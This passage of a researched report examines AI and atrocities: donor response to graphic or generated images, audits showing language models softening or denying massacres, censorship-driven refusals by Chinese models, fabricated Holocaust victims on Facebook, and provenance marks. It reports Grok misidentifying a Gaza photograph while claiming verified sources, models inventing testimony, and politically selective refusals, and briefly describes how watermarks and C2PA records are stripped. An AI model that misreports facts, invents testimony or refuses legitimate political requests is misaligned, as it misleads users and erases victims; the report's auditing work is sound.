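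The experiments on Ukraine, which the journal published in January 2025, don't overturn the reviewers' first claim, because Kraitzman and colleagues avoided gory pictures so as not to distress participants. They write that highly vivid images might increase empathy or make people look away, and they leave the question open. Their experiments do provide evidence that reports of civilian deaths can change opinion without gore. In the experiment that compared civilians with soldiers, they used no pictures, because the available photographs of military casualties were too graphic or too ambiguous.

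### If donors know the picture is generated

A charity appeal that uses a generated picture shows a person who does not exist, and donors who know this might give less.

A label might make a picture less upsetting to some donors. False Hollywood copyright notices led men, but not women, to rate gory pictures less negatively. But people who rate a picture less negatively do not always give less.

The second reason is that a charity can't honestly promise that a donation will go to a generated child, whereas Västfjäll's students read that their money would go to Rokia. A labelled picture therefore illustrates a statistic instead of showing an identifiable victim. If identification increases giving, the label should reduce donations. If Hart's results are closer to the truth, the reduction should be small, because those participants offered about as much when they saw no picture. The charity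 would then also gain very little from generating a picture.

These are predictions from related experiments, none of which measured what donors do when a charity labels a picture as AI-generated. A good test would randomly assign people to see the same appeal with a real photograph, a labelled AI-generated picture, the same generated picture unlabelled, or no picture, and let them donate money they had already earned. Researchers should then tell participants which picture they had seen and ask whether they would give to the charity again, because a charity that hid a picture's origin might raise more at first but lose those donors permanently when a journalist found out.

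The size and wording of a label would probably matter too. Readers may miss a small credit in a corner, which would then protect the charity legally without informing anyone. Donors who read "illustration based on interviews with twelve families" learn that the picture draws on real people's accounts, which they wouldn't learn from "made with AI". Aid agencies also have reasons to consider generated pictures that don't depend on raising more money, such as protecting real victims' privacy.

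### Whether graphic detail does any of the work

Most of this research compares one victim with many, or civilians with soldiers. To measure the effect of graphic detail, researchers have to vary only the injury, and they have come closest to doing so with animals. *A scoping review into the impact of animal imagery on pro-environmental outcomes* describes an experiment in which British adults divided a donation between two photographs of rhinos. They gave more to the photograph of a dead, bloodied rhino than to the one of a living rhino with visible injuries. In another experiment, American students who watched a film about whaling were more willing to help when it contained gorier scenes, and also when it showed activists successfully saving whales.

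The evidence for shocking images is limited, according to the review. The rhino photographs differed in whether the animal was alive as well as in the amount of blood. People also saw them side by side, which invited a comparison that a donor who sees only one appeal doesn't make. The whaling film supports a more useful point, that shock needs to come with something people can do. So does research on health and climate campaigns, where frightening messages that offer no remedy can lead people to deny the problem or distrust the messenger. The Red Cross fund gave people who had seen the Kurdi photograph an immediate way to help.

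The evidence on human victims concerns suffering more than wounds. In a series of studies with British participants, Zagefka (2021, *Perceived human and material costs of disasters as drivers of donations*) found that appeals emphasising the human cost of a disaster drew more donations than appeals emphasising material damage. The human cost in these appeals was psychological suffering and trauma, which a writer can describe without mentioning an injury. *Charitable crowdfunding donation-intention estimation depending on emotional project images* reports an experiment in which donors made similar decisions whether the picture was positive or negative. In interviews, some donors said that a picture of a smiling child had made them regret the poor conditions she lived in.

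Grizzard's experiment suggests that graphic detail may make people angrier and more eager for their government to intervene, but there is no good evidence that it makes them give more to human victims. The best evidence that it increases giving involves animal victims, and the photograph with the most famous effect on giving showed no injury. The case for featuring an identifiable person is also weaker than charities have assumed, since the average effect is close to zero in the largest tests. Learning that civilians have died has more consistent effects, especially when people already support the civilians' side, and a written sentence is enough to convey this.

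The research weakens one common reason for asking a model for explicit pictures. Suppose a campaigner wants a photorealistic image of a starving child with every rib showing, because she thinks nobody will give otherwise. She may be right about her own audience, but on this evidence a developer has little reason to treat her belief as a justification for the extra detail. She would probably do at least as well with a true account of one family who agreed to tell their story and a clear explanation of what a donation pays for.

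The same applies to a user who asks for a picture of yesterday's air strike because he wants his friends to care about it. In the text-only experiment, a short report of civilian casualties was enough to raise support for helping the country under attack. His friends could check such a report against the news and decide for themselves what kind of help they were being asked to support.

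## How models make real atrocities look milder than they were

A short report of an attack informs people only if it includes the important facts, and language models often leave some of them out. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* with 500 disputed events from 45 countries and regions. For each event, they wrote a factual account based on mainstream scholarship and an account of the distorted version that a government or political movement has promoted. A language model turned each event into 11 kinds of request, including a plain question, a textbook passage, a museum label and a social media post. Five medium-sized models answered the resulting 5,500 prompts, and three more models judged whether each answer was closer to the factual account.

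Even with neutral prompts, the best model, Grok-3-mini, failed that test in 10.6% of its answers, and the worst, Mistral-7B, failed in 31.6%. Only 0.8% to 4.2% of the failures presented the distorted account as true. Many more mentioned the event but removed or softened its worst facts. These answers made up 54.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures and were common in every model. Ortu and colleagues give the examples of a genocide described as "population displacement during conflict" and a state-engineered famine described as "agricultural difficulties".

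The percentages are approximate. No professional historian worked on the accounts, and the judges gave a failed answer exactly the same grade only 59% of the time. They were more reliable at telling whether an answer leaned towards the facts. When five people marked a sample of 30 answers, the judges' majority verdict matched theirs 86% of the time. All five models are weaker than today's best, which may do better.

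### Leaving out gore and leaving out facts

Softening is easiest to see by comparing two sentences about the same event. The softened versions below are invented, in the style the audits describe.

| Softened | Fuller | What the softened version leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lives were lost when the 1989 protests in Beijing came to an end. | In June 1989 Chinese soldiers shot and killed hundreds of civilians in Beijing, possibly thousands. | Who killed them, how, and how many |
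| Ethnic clashes in Rwanda in 1994 cost many lives on both sides. | Hutu soldiers, militias and civilians murdered at least 500,000 Tutsi in Rwanda in 1994. | That one group was trying to exterminate the other |
| Ukraine experienced agricultural difficulties in 1932 and 1933. | Soviet officials seized Ukrainian peasants' grain and stopped them from leaving, and at least 3.9 million people starved. | That anyone died, and that officials caused it |
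| Many Jews perished in the tragic events at Babyn Yar. | German SS and police units shot about 33,000 Jews in two days at Babyn Yar, a ravine in Kyiv. | The killers, the method and the scale |

None of the fuller sentences describes a wound, so a developer could forbid all gore without losing any of this information. Readers don't need to know what the bodies looked like to understand what happened, but they do need to know that soldiers did the shooting.

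Passive verbs such as "were lost" make it easy to leave out the killer because the sentence is grammatical without one. They can be appropriate when nobody knows who was responsible, but then the writer should say so. Calling a massacre "clashes" is worse because it falsely implies that two sides were fighting each other.

Even a gory account can also omit essential facts. A page that described severed limbs in a Rwandan church without saying who attacked the people sheltering there would horrify readers and leave them thinking that violence had simply broken out.

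Leaving out gore is easiest to confuse with leaving out facts when the subject is the method of killing. Words like "shot", "gassed" and "starved" are violent, but they also describe how people died. A filter that treated every such word as graphic content would remove the method along with the gore.

### Few sources, unevenly spread

In 2023 Makhortykh and colleagues argued that a model tends to repeat whichever account dominates its training data. Because much of the evidence is still in undigitised archives, that data may include only a few summaries of a lesser-known atrocity, often written from a Western point of view. The model may then produce "watered-down" generalities, which they liken to masked censorship because the reader gets an answer and may not notice that the substance is missing. This could get worse if developers learn from the answers users rate highly, because the model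 may then produce only a few standard versions of each event.

A model's training data leaves out killings that happened after the data was collected. A model trained on text up to the summer of 2025 has no information about the October 2025 massacres in El Fasher, Sudan, unless it searches the web. Its answer then depends on the reports it finds, some of which may be unverified.

Several of the same researchers later tested the argument about scarce data. In *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*, Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues (2025) put yes-or-no questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked nine questions about each of four atrocities, in English and one other relevant language. Most of the questions came from common denialist claims, such as the claim that greedy peasants caused the Holodomor, the famine of 1932–33 in Soviet Ukraine. The models got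 37 of 370 answers wrong: two about the Holodomor, five about the Holocaust, ten about Rwanda and 20 about Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, 18 of them in response to questions in Khmer.

Khmer makes up about 0.12% of web content and English about 20%, which fits the argument that models do worse in languages with less text. But the models did about as well in Ukrainian as in English, although Ukrainian makes up only 0.44%, so a shortage of text can't be the whole explanation. One model, Mixtral, could barely process Khmer and once answered "Angkor Wat" when asked whether the Vietnamese had carried out the Cambodian genocide.

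Some of the wrong answers clearly softened the atrocity. In Khmer, ChatGPT described the Khmer Rouge as a faction within Democratic Kampuchea, the state that the Khmer Rouge ran, which shifts blame from the regime to a few bad members. Other errors made someone look guiltier. Eight of ten answers said that the international tribunal for Rwanda had convicted Théoneste Bagosora, an army officer, of conspiracy to commit genocide, when it had convicted him of genocide but not of conspiracy.

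The published answer key also appears to contain a mistake. It marks models correct for denying that the Khmer Rouge committed genocide against the Vietnamese in Cambodia, although the paper notes that a tribunal found that they had. The error rate for Cambodia is therefore less certain than it looks.

An earlier test of harder questions had much worse results. In September 2023, *High-Risk Memories?* tested ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google Bard with 74 questions about wartime atrocities in Ukraine, asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Even the best combinations of chatbot and language gave fully accurate answers only about half the time. The chatbots did best on general questions about the Holocaust and worst on killings of Ukrainians. ChatGPT answered none of the questions about those killings fully correctly in Ukrainian, the language the victims' descendants would be most likely to use.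 Bard claimed that the 1941 pogrom in Lviv was the only time Ukrainians took part in killing Jews. Newer models have since replaced all three.

None of the three audits covers the Armenian genocide. Ortu and colleagues left Turkey out because their dataset already contained many examples of genocide denial.

### Training that rewards inoffensive answers

After initial training, developers adjust a model using ratings of its answers, and both the raters and the written policies tend to favour a polite, careful tone. *High-Risk Memories?* suggests that this stage is one reason chatbots add moral statements to answers about atrocities. ChatGPT did so in more than half of its English and Russian answers. Bard described killings in Ukraine as "dark chapters" of history, a phrase that identifies no killer or victim despite its severe tone, and often ended with a lesson about tolerance or remembrance.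 Bing Chat added moral statements to more than 60% of its Ukrainian answers about killings of Ukrainians but to none of its English ones.

Training a model to soften its answers to graphic requests carries a similar risk. If the helpfulness grader in OpenAI's safe completion method doesn't check whether an answer includes the killers' identity, the death toll and the method of killing, the model can omit those facts along with the wounds without losing reward.

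Filtering training data could have the same effect. Makhortykh and colleagues worry that developers may screen out the material that human rights groups collect as evidence of war crimes, because it is violent. A model trained on what remained would reflect official statements about an attack more than survivors' testimony.

Users can also ask models to soften an atrocity. In a second round, Ortu and colleagues told the models to give the distorted version, for example by asking for a social media post defending a country against "false accusations" about an event. Between 80.7% and 96.9% of the answers then failed the factual test. Some of these answers simply followed an open request for one-sided writing, which a debating coach might legitimately want. But someone who sincerely believes that the accusations are false would get a fluent post confirming that belief.

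### Chinese models on Tiananmen and Xinjiang

The Chinese state tells companies what their models must not discuss. *The party's AI* (2025), by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, describes a national standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of test questions on forbidden subjects but fewer than 5% of acceptable questions. Forbidden content includes anything that breaches "core socialist values" or incites subversion.

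ASPI showed four Chinese models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a set of images that included photographs of the Tiananmen Square massacre and of Uyghur protests. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, in north-western China, where the government has detained them on a mass scale. ASPI asked the models, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, to describe each image and explain its likely context or significance.

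Alibaba's Qwen3 VL responded to fewer than 30% of the sensitive images when ASPI used Alibaba's international service. The same model responded to 98% in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese and 65% in Traditional Chinese when an American company hosted it. The filters on Alibaba's service therefore caused many of the refusals, but some were probably trained into the model, since they persisted when another company ran it.

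When the models did answer, they often played down the events. The Chinese models consistently avoided words such as "crackdown" when they described the Tiananmen pictures, and three of the four tended to present the event as necessary for social order. For Uyghur images, the same three often used terms such as "deradicalisation", "poverty alleviation" and "training". GPT-5 and Gemini were more likely to mention the crackdown. ASPI counted keywords, so it would miss a model that described the killing in other words. It also thinks the fourth Chinese model, DeepSeek's VL2, may have been too weak to recognise some of the scenes.

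In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu compared text models on 145 questions about Chinese politics, including subjects the government is known to censor. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five others at most 2.8%. The Chinese models also tended to give more completely inaccurate answers, up to 22% for DeepSeek. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. Pan and Xu stress that they can't prove regulation caused the difference. The timing is consistent with that explanation, because the Chinese model with the fewest refusals was the only one released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023.

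Some models deny atrocities rather than soften them. *The CCP accidentally made great model organisms*, a post by researchers who use Chinese models to study how to extract concealed knowledge, quotes a version of Qwen3 calling the Uyghur issue "an outright lie by people with bad intentions".

A model's answers often depend on the language of the question. CAISI, a unit of the US Department of Commerce that evaluates AI models, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model released in November 2025, agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% when questioned in English. Someone who tested it only in English would conclude that it was fairly open.

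The clearest evidence that the subject itself triggers refusals comes from changing one detail of a request at a time. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that were identical except for the setting, which was China, a foreign country or a fictional place. The Chinese models were much more likely to refuse the Chinese version. These requests concerned criticism and protest, but the method would work just as well for massacres, and it would also detect a model that protected some other government.

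### American models repeat some of the same wording

Censorship in China also affects models made elsewhere, through the text they learn from. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* that traced Chinese state-coordinated media into CulturaX, a large public dataset for training language models. Several GPT and Claude models could reproduce distinctive phrases from such media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) found signs of this influence in ChatGPT by comparing its answers in Simplified Chinese, used in mainland China, with those in Traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

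The American Security Project, a US think tank, asked leading chatbots about Tiananmen. According to Briefly's *Top AI models parrot Chinese propaganda, report finds*, most used passive language that avoided naming the killers or the victims. When asked in Chinese, only ChatGPT called the event a massacre.

Models are also cautious about repressive governments other than China's. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for leaflets and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of those about freer ones (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). Some refusals cited a general rule against criticising named leaders, though the same model would criticise Donald Trump or King Charles. A campaigner who asks for a leaflet about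 a massacre is therefore more likely to be refused if the government responsible restricts speech.

Newer models vary in how they handle such facts. In July, *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 recent models on 50 factual claims critical of China, including the violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests and the mass detention of Uyghurs. For ten of the 19, compliance on these claims fell by less than ten percentage points compared with other political material. Claude Opus 5 complied more often on the claims about China (83%) than on harmless political ones (70%). Several companies have therefore built models that handle such facts normally.

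### Handsome pictures and the wrong soldiers

Image models can make an atrocity look milder by making the picture attractive. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained its first public versions largely on pictures that another program had predicted people would find attractive. This training suits landscapes, but it may give a picture of a famine warm evening light, clear skin and a balanced composition, so that viewers underestimate how ill starving people are. Most audits have scored text rather than images, so nobody knows how large this effect is. A developer could measure it by asking historians to compare generated scenes with archive photographs for body weight, clothing and crowding. *High-Risk Memories?* cites a 2025 study by Laba, Roman and Parmelee which found that generated images of war tend to make the recent past look more uniform than it was.

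In the best-known failure, which involved no violence, users asked Google's Gemini in February 2024 for pictures of German soldiers in 1943, and some of the results showed people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. It explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Google began restoring the feature that August.

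The tuning had a reasonable purpose, since image models otherwise tend to draw doctors and executives as white men. But Nazi Germany persecuted and murdered people because of their supposed race, and a picture of a racially diverse German army hides that. A pupil who saw one on a classroom poster could reasonably doubt that the regime was racist.

By contrast, Google's later Nano Banana 2 often returned no image for prompts about race in the stereotype test described earlier. Refusing avoids giving pupils a false picture, but it doesn't help a teacher who needs an accurate one.

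### Respect, neutrality and disputed events

Respect for the dead is the usual defence of mild wording. It is a good reason to leave out the condition of a body, which relatives may not want strangers to read about, but not to leave out the killers. In Ortu and colleagues' test, museum labels and commemorative speeches were among the formats with the most failures, while fact checks and history textbooks had some of the fewest. The texts people write to honour victims were therefore more likely to lose the facts about their deaths. Lack of space doesn't justify these omissions either, because even a 280-character social media post has room for any of the fuller sentences in the table above.

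A more serious defence is that many events are disputed and a model shouldn't take sides. Historians do revise their conclusions, as Ortu and colleagues acknowledge about their own factual accounts. Ulloa and colleagues warn that a confident yes or no about genocide can be as misleading as false balance. In their Rwanda example, Llama's answer added, unprompted, that Tutsi forces had committed atrocities against Hutu refugees in eastern Zaire in 1996 and 1997, and described as debated whether those killings were genocide. The Rwandan government treats any mention of such killings as denial of the genocide against the Tutsi. Following the government's line would leave out real victims, but giving the two sets of killings equal weight would suggest two equal genocides. A model can avoid both errors by describing each separately, with its own killers, victims and scale.

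Turkey's government accepts that large numbers of Armenians died during the First World War but rejects the word "genocide", which most historians of the subject use. In September 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, and Israel rejected the finding. In both cases a model can report who uses the word and who rejects it. It should still be specific about everything else for which there is good evidence, such as who carried out a particular air strike or how many people it killed.

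Estimates of deaths in the Holodomor range from about 3.9 million to 7 million, so a model should give the range. ChatGPT also gave a range, 30,000 to 60,000, for the number of Jews killed at Babyn Yar in September 1941. This looked equally careful, but it was less accurate than the established figure of about 33,000.

If a model lacks reliable information, it should say so. *High-Risk Memories?* recommends that chatbots decline questions they cannot answer properly, which would help most with lesser-known atrocities. A partial answer is often better than declining. For a village massacre with few records, a model might write that soldiers killed at least forty people, that witnesses disagree about which unit was responsible, and that no court has investigated. This states what is known and stays neutral about which unit did it. Writing "clashes in the area left dozens dead" would omit that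 soldiers did the killing and wrongly suggest a battle.

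## How generated images and texts create false atrocities

Generated accounts can invent events as well as omit them. The best-documented fabrications concern the Holocaust, and many come from Facebook pages that post about invented victims to make money.

### The invented victims on Facebook

Until late March 2024, the page "90's History" was the official profile of the Tennessee State Fire Marshal's Office. Provereno's *Holocaust for Sale* (2025) traced its history and found nearly a dozen similar pages, some of which hackers may have taken over. By May 2025 these pages were posting short biographies of Holocaust victims, with AI-generated portraits of beautiful, elegantly dressed children. Many of the names came from the database of Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, but the birthplaces, dates and deaths were fictional. Several posts described a Bluma Kestenberg who was born in Kraków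 in 1928 and died in Auschwitz in 1943. The database lists only two women of that name, born elsewhere in 1889 and 1909.

Other posts copied real biographies from the Auschwitz Memorial, the museum at the former camp, and replaced the photographs with generated images. Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media* compares a grainy photograph of Helena Waterman-de Jong, a Dutch Jewish woman deported in 1942, with the polished portrait published by the page "90's History". The page also invented a birthday scene with a cake for Léon Gorfinkel, a French Jewish child murdered in the camp.

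The Auschwitz memorial first warned about the Facebook pages in May 2025. In a later statement, quoted in PetaPixel's *Auschwitz Museum Asks Facebook Page to Stop Making AI Pictures* (2025), it called the AI pictures a "profound act of disrespect" and said these digital inventions were "often stylized or sanitized". A single picture can therefore be both fabricated and sanitised. The memorial reported "90's History" and another page, "Timeless Tales", to Meta, which replied that the posts broke none of its rules.

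More invented victims appeared that summer, including a camp violinist called "Henek" and Hannelore Kaufmann, a curly-haired girl on a tricycle who had supposedly died in Auschwitz at 13. The Express Tribune's *Holocaust AI fakes spark alarm* (2025) reported that no such girl existed.

In August 2025 the BBC traced many of the pictures to a network of people in Pakistan who were earning money from Meta's programme that pays popular creators. One account claimed to have made $20,000 from such schemes, a figure the BBC could not verify. A man who worked in the same Facebook groups, but said he made no Holocaust images, had not known what "Holocaust" meant. He estimated that Western views paid eight times as much as Asian ones. In one instructional video, a creator asked a chatbot for historical events to post about, and its suggestions included the Holocaust. Provereno estimated that a post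 with 9,600 likes might have earned only about $77, but the pages published 10 to 50 posts a day.

After the BBC asked about several of the profiles, Meta removed some of them, including ones the memorial had flagged in June. Meta said it acted because the pages impersonated others or had been traded, and that the fake images themselves did not violate its content policies. By that reasoning, an image of an invented victim could have stayed up if the page that posted it was honestly run.

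### What memorials and governments did in 2026

On 13 January 2026 German memorials, archives and museums published an open letter, which Gedenkstätten Hamburg also signed. They asked platforms to look for AI-generated Holocaust content without waiting for complaints, let users report it as misinformation, and stop paying the accounts behind it. They also wanted platforms to label all AI-generated content, remove anything unlabelled, and work with historians on detection. According to Rinke and Mackenzie's Reuters article *Alarm in Germany over AI Holocaust imagery*, Germany's culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, supported labelling and, where necessary, removal.

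TikTok replied that it wanted to exclude the accounts from payment. Iris Groschek, a historian at the Hamburg memorials, said in late January that no American company had answered, according to CBS News' *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day* (2026). Meta told German television that it had deleted accounts reported to it and that detecting AI-generated content was technically difficult.

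That summer Benjamin Possin collected 50 fake pictures and 50 fake videos from Facebook for the Neuengamme memorial in Hamburg. Possin's *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* reports that Meta had labelled 52% of the pictures but only 16% of the videos, and that 56% of the posts had no label from either Meta or the account that posted them. Possin gathered the sample by hand, so these percentages may not hold for Facebook as a whole. The median post had 115 likes and none went viral, but the posts came from 60 accounts, and Possin considers the quantity of fakes the problem.

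Only 11% of the posts showed dead or badly injured prisoners. A third showed prisoners helping one another, and 28% showed freed prisoners accepting food or thanking Allied soldiers. Possin concludes that these fakes romanticise the Holocaust more than they play it down.

The pages also posted about people who were still alive. *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait* (Summers, 2026) describes a post about Peter Kraus, a retired doctor in Queensland, that included a false childhood portrait and said the Nazis had sent him to Auschwitz. Kraus, whose memoir describes how a bombed bridge diverted his train, said he never went there. Another post showed a generated portrait of Regina Zielinski, who survived Sobibor and died in 2014. A history teacher searching for a photograph of a Sobibor prisoner could easily find that portrait and show it to her class.

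On 2 December 2026 Meta announced that users must label realistic AI-generated pictures, video and sound. It will limit the reach of posts that break the rule and stop recommending repeat offenders to new audiences. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, doubts that Meta will enforce the rule well. The rule concerns disclosure, so it still allows a labelled picture of an invented victim.

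### Why invented victims help deniers

Pawel Sawicki, the Auschwitz Memorial's deputy spokesman, told Agence France-Presse (AFP) that if some victims are fake, someone could claim that "the whole thing is made up". NDTV carried the report. A search of the records for Hannelore Kaufmann will correctly find no one by that name. A denier can then present that result as typical to cast doubt on every other name.

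The inference is bad because the evidence for the murders includes the Nazis' own documents, the remains of the camps and the testimony of thousands of people. But deniers only need to make readers suspicious. Fakes about real people may be even more useful to them, because they can list the contradictions between the false post about Peter Kraus and his memoir, then accuse the survivor of lying.

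Sawicki told the BBC that people had begun commenting that the memorial's genuine photographs were AI-generated. Nobody has measured how common this reaction is or whether it leads to denial. Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the Buchenwald memorial, sees denial and trivialisation among some young visitors, but he links these attitudes to areas of eastern Germany where far-right thinking dominates, so they have causes other than generated pictures.

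### Invented quotations and testimony

Language models can fabricate atrocities in text alone. UNESCO, the United Nations' education and culture agency, published Makhortykh's *AI and the Holocaust* (2024), which describes how ChatGPT invented a "Holocaust by drowning", a campaign in which the Nazis supposedly drowned Jews in rivers and lakes. Someone who half remembers that Hungarian fascists shot Jews on the bank of the Danube in Budapest might believe the story.

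Google's Bard invented eyewitness testimony when users asked about less well-known massacres. Makhortykh attributes such inventions partly to "data voids", subjects on which a model has seen very little text. This explanation fits the audit in *High-Risk Memories?*, where chatbots were usually accurate about Babyn Yar but worse on the 1941 massacre in Liubar, a small Ukrainian town. A model predicts which words are likely to come next, and accounts of massacres usually quote witnesses, so the model may well produce a quotation even when it has no real one to draw on.

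*The Mnemonic Paradox* (Makhortykh, 2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 18.6% of Americans and 12.7% of Germans said they had used chatbots to learn about the Holocaust. Makhortykh and Elizaveta Kuznetsova use the term "routine Holocaust distortion" for errors that arise from ordinary questions rather than from attempts to deceive.

*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) suggests that models still invent scenes. The experiment compared AI-written autobiography with records of the life it described. When current models from two companies had no records to work from, the main scene failed verification on every day sampled. The study covers one person's life and does not concern atrocity, but asking a model what a named victim saw on a certain morning in 1943 is a request for the same kind of scene.

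People can also use models to rewrite real testimony. Renee Salt, who was born in Poland in 1929 and survived Auschwitz and Bergen-Belsen, published a memoir in 2025 with the journalist Kate Thompson after 18 months of interviews and research. According to the NZ Herald, Thompson said that thieves had rewritten it with AI and sold the results on Amazon under antisemitic pen names. Amazon removed the books, according to Jewish News' *Scammers use AI to rewrite and sell Holocaust survivor's memoir*.

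The rule against inventing wounds for real victims also applies to quotations. A model that finds no testimony from a named source should instead offer to describe what historians know.

### Generated victims in current wars

People following the news encounter invented victims of current wars. In 2025, pictures of a tearful girl in Ukrainian uniform, supposedly spending her birthday at the front, spread on Facebook and X. According to Provereno, the Italian fact-checking project Open traced them to profiles advertising online T-shirt shops. The sellers probably cared more about attention than about influencing the war, but viewers still felt sorry for a soldier who did not exist.

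Other fakes seem designed to affect the war. In November 2025 NBC News reported on generated videos that showed Ukrainian soldiers weeping, surrendering or begging not to go to the front. At least one used the face of a Russian streamer living in exile. Each clip was plausible because real soldiers weep and surrender. Viewers who saw many of them could conclude that the Ukrainian army was collapsing.

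A fake can also discredit real victims. A generated picture of a film crew staging children's suffering in flooded Gaza, which circulated in November 2026, gave people a false reason to doubt genuine photographs of the flood. After gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, another generated picture appeared to show a make-up artist applying fake blood to the lawyer Arsen Ostrovsky, who was in hospital with a head wound from the attack.

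### The liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage wrongdoers gain when people can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Even if nobody has faked the event in question, an army accused of a massacre can gain this advantage by saying that genuine video of it looks generated, as long as the public knows that generated videos exist.

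In *The Liar's Dividend*, published online by the *American Political Science Review* in 2024, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians can gain support by calling a scandal misinformation. In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, people learned of a scandal involving a politician, and some also saw the politician make this claim. The claim raised support for the politician, among opponents as well as allies, when people read about the scandal, but it largely failed when they saw video. The experiments concerned scandals rather than killings, and they predate today's video generators. If people no longer trust video, such claims may work against it too, but newer experiments would have to confirm that.

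An earlier study by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) had results closer to what the Auschwitz Memorial has seen in its comments. They showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a synthetic video of Barack Obama. Viewers were more likely to be uncertain than deceived, and uncertainty reduced their trust in news on social media.

Detection software and chatbots can make false denials seem authoritative. In October 2023 the Israeli prime minister's office published a photograph of an infant's burned body after the Hamas attack. A free online detector classed it as AI-generated, and people used the result to call the killing a hoax. Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, found no sign that AI had generated the photograph.

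In August 2025 AFP published a picture by its photographer Omar al-Qattaa of Mariam Dawwas, a severely malnourished nine-year-old, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. When X users asked the chatbot Grok about the picture, it wrongly answered that it showed Amal Hussain, a starving girl in Yemen, in 2018. Grok's replies first claimed to rely on verified sources, then acknowledged the error after users objected, and later repeated it. People accused Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament who had shared the photograph, of spreading disinformation. Grok also told users that the video of Charlie Kirk's shooting was an edited joke and that Kirk was fine.

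Grok mistook a photograph of Mariam Dawwas for a 2018 photograph of Amal Hussain. The mistake is understandable because a chatbot that examines a picture without searching for its source compares it with patterns from training, and the 2018 photograph was famous while Mariam's was only days old. A reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of the same file, would have been a better test because no copy of Mariam's photograph existed from before August 2025.

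Visual mistakes are becoming a less reliable way to spot fake images. Amateur Photographer's *Historians alarmed by fake AI Holocaust photos on Facebook* (2026) describes a fake photo of Bergen-Belsen in which a dead prisoner has three legs. Mareike Kelzenberg, a historian at the Sandbostel memorial, looks for excessive sharpness, repeated faces and the wrong uniforms, but notes that generators now add grain and blur. She also checks whether the post names a source, which is harder for better generators to fake.

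If a user uploads a photograph of a dead child and asks whether it is real, a model should look for the photographer, the agency and the earliest copy, and report what it finds, rather than guess from how the picture looks. If it finds nothing, it should say it doesn't know, because answering "probably AI" would be a serious accusation against whoever took the picture.

### How provenance data works and what removes it

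Provenance data lets software check a file's origin instead of judging its appearance. The most widely used standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. After making a picture, the generator calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if the image data changes. It puts the hash in a record that also names the tool and marks the picture as AI-generated. The company that runs the generator then signs the record with a secret digital key and attaches it to the file.

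Anyone with suitable software can recalculate the hash. If it matches the recorded one and the signature is valid, the file has not changed since that company signed it. Forging the signature is very hard, but people can easily remove the whole record. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many platforms and editing programs strip it when they save a copy.

SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, slightly changes a picture's pixels in a pattern that people can't see but a matching detector can find. It usually survives screenshots, cropping and compression, but heavier processing can remove such marks. In 2024 Xuandong Zhao and colleagues added noise to watermarked pictures and had a generative model rebuild them. This defeated the invisible watermarks they tested, which did not include SynthID.

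OpenAI adds both metadata and a watermark to images made with ChatGPT Images 2.5, so that the watermark may remain if the metadata is lost. The company acknowledges that no single solution exists and that, without safeguards, the model's greater realism could make fakes of real events more convincing.

| Mark | What it can show | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA record | Which tool made the file, and that nobody has altered it since | Screenshots, re-saving, platforms that strip metadata |
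| SynthID watermark | That a participating company's generator made or edited the picture | Heavy processing |
| Visible label | That the poster or platform says AI made it | Cropping, or posting a fresh copy |
| Archive's signature | That a scan is the one the archive published | Nothing alters the original, but a copy can lose the signature |

A picture without a provenance mark may come from a camera, a generator that doesn't add one, or a screenshot. Provenance data can therefore expose some fakes but cannot by itself show that a photograph is genuine.

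The last row of the table concerns that second problem. In October 2026 the German government and Google's charitable arm, Google.org, gave €400,000 to the Global Authentic Memory Initiative. Tachles' *Gegen Holocaustfälschungen* (2026) explains that archives will attach a digital fingerprint, a time stamp and the institution's signature to their scans. The concentration camp memorials at Dachau and Flossenbürg ran the first pilots. Deniers could still claim that an archive had signed a forgery, but they would have to accuse a named institution instead of just saying that everything online is fake.

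### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of generators to mark synthetic pictures, sound, video and text in a form that software can read. People who use a generator to publish a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as generated or altered media that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. For an obviously artistic or fictional work, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough. Users must also disclose that a text is generated if it informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

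These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Under an amendment, companies whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, so all the duties now apply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

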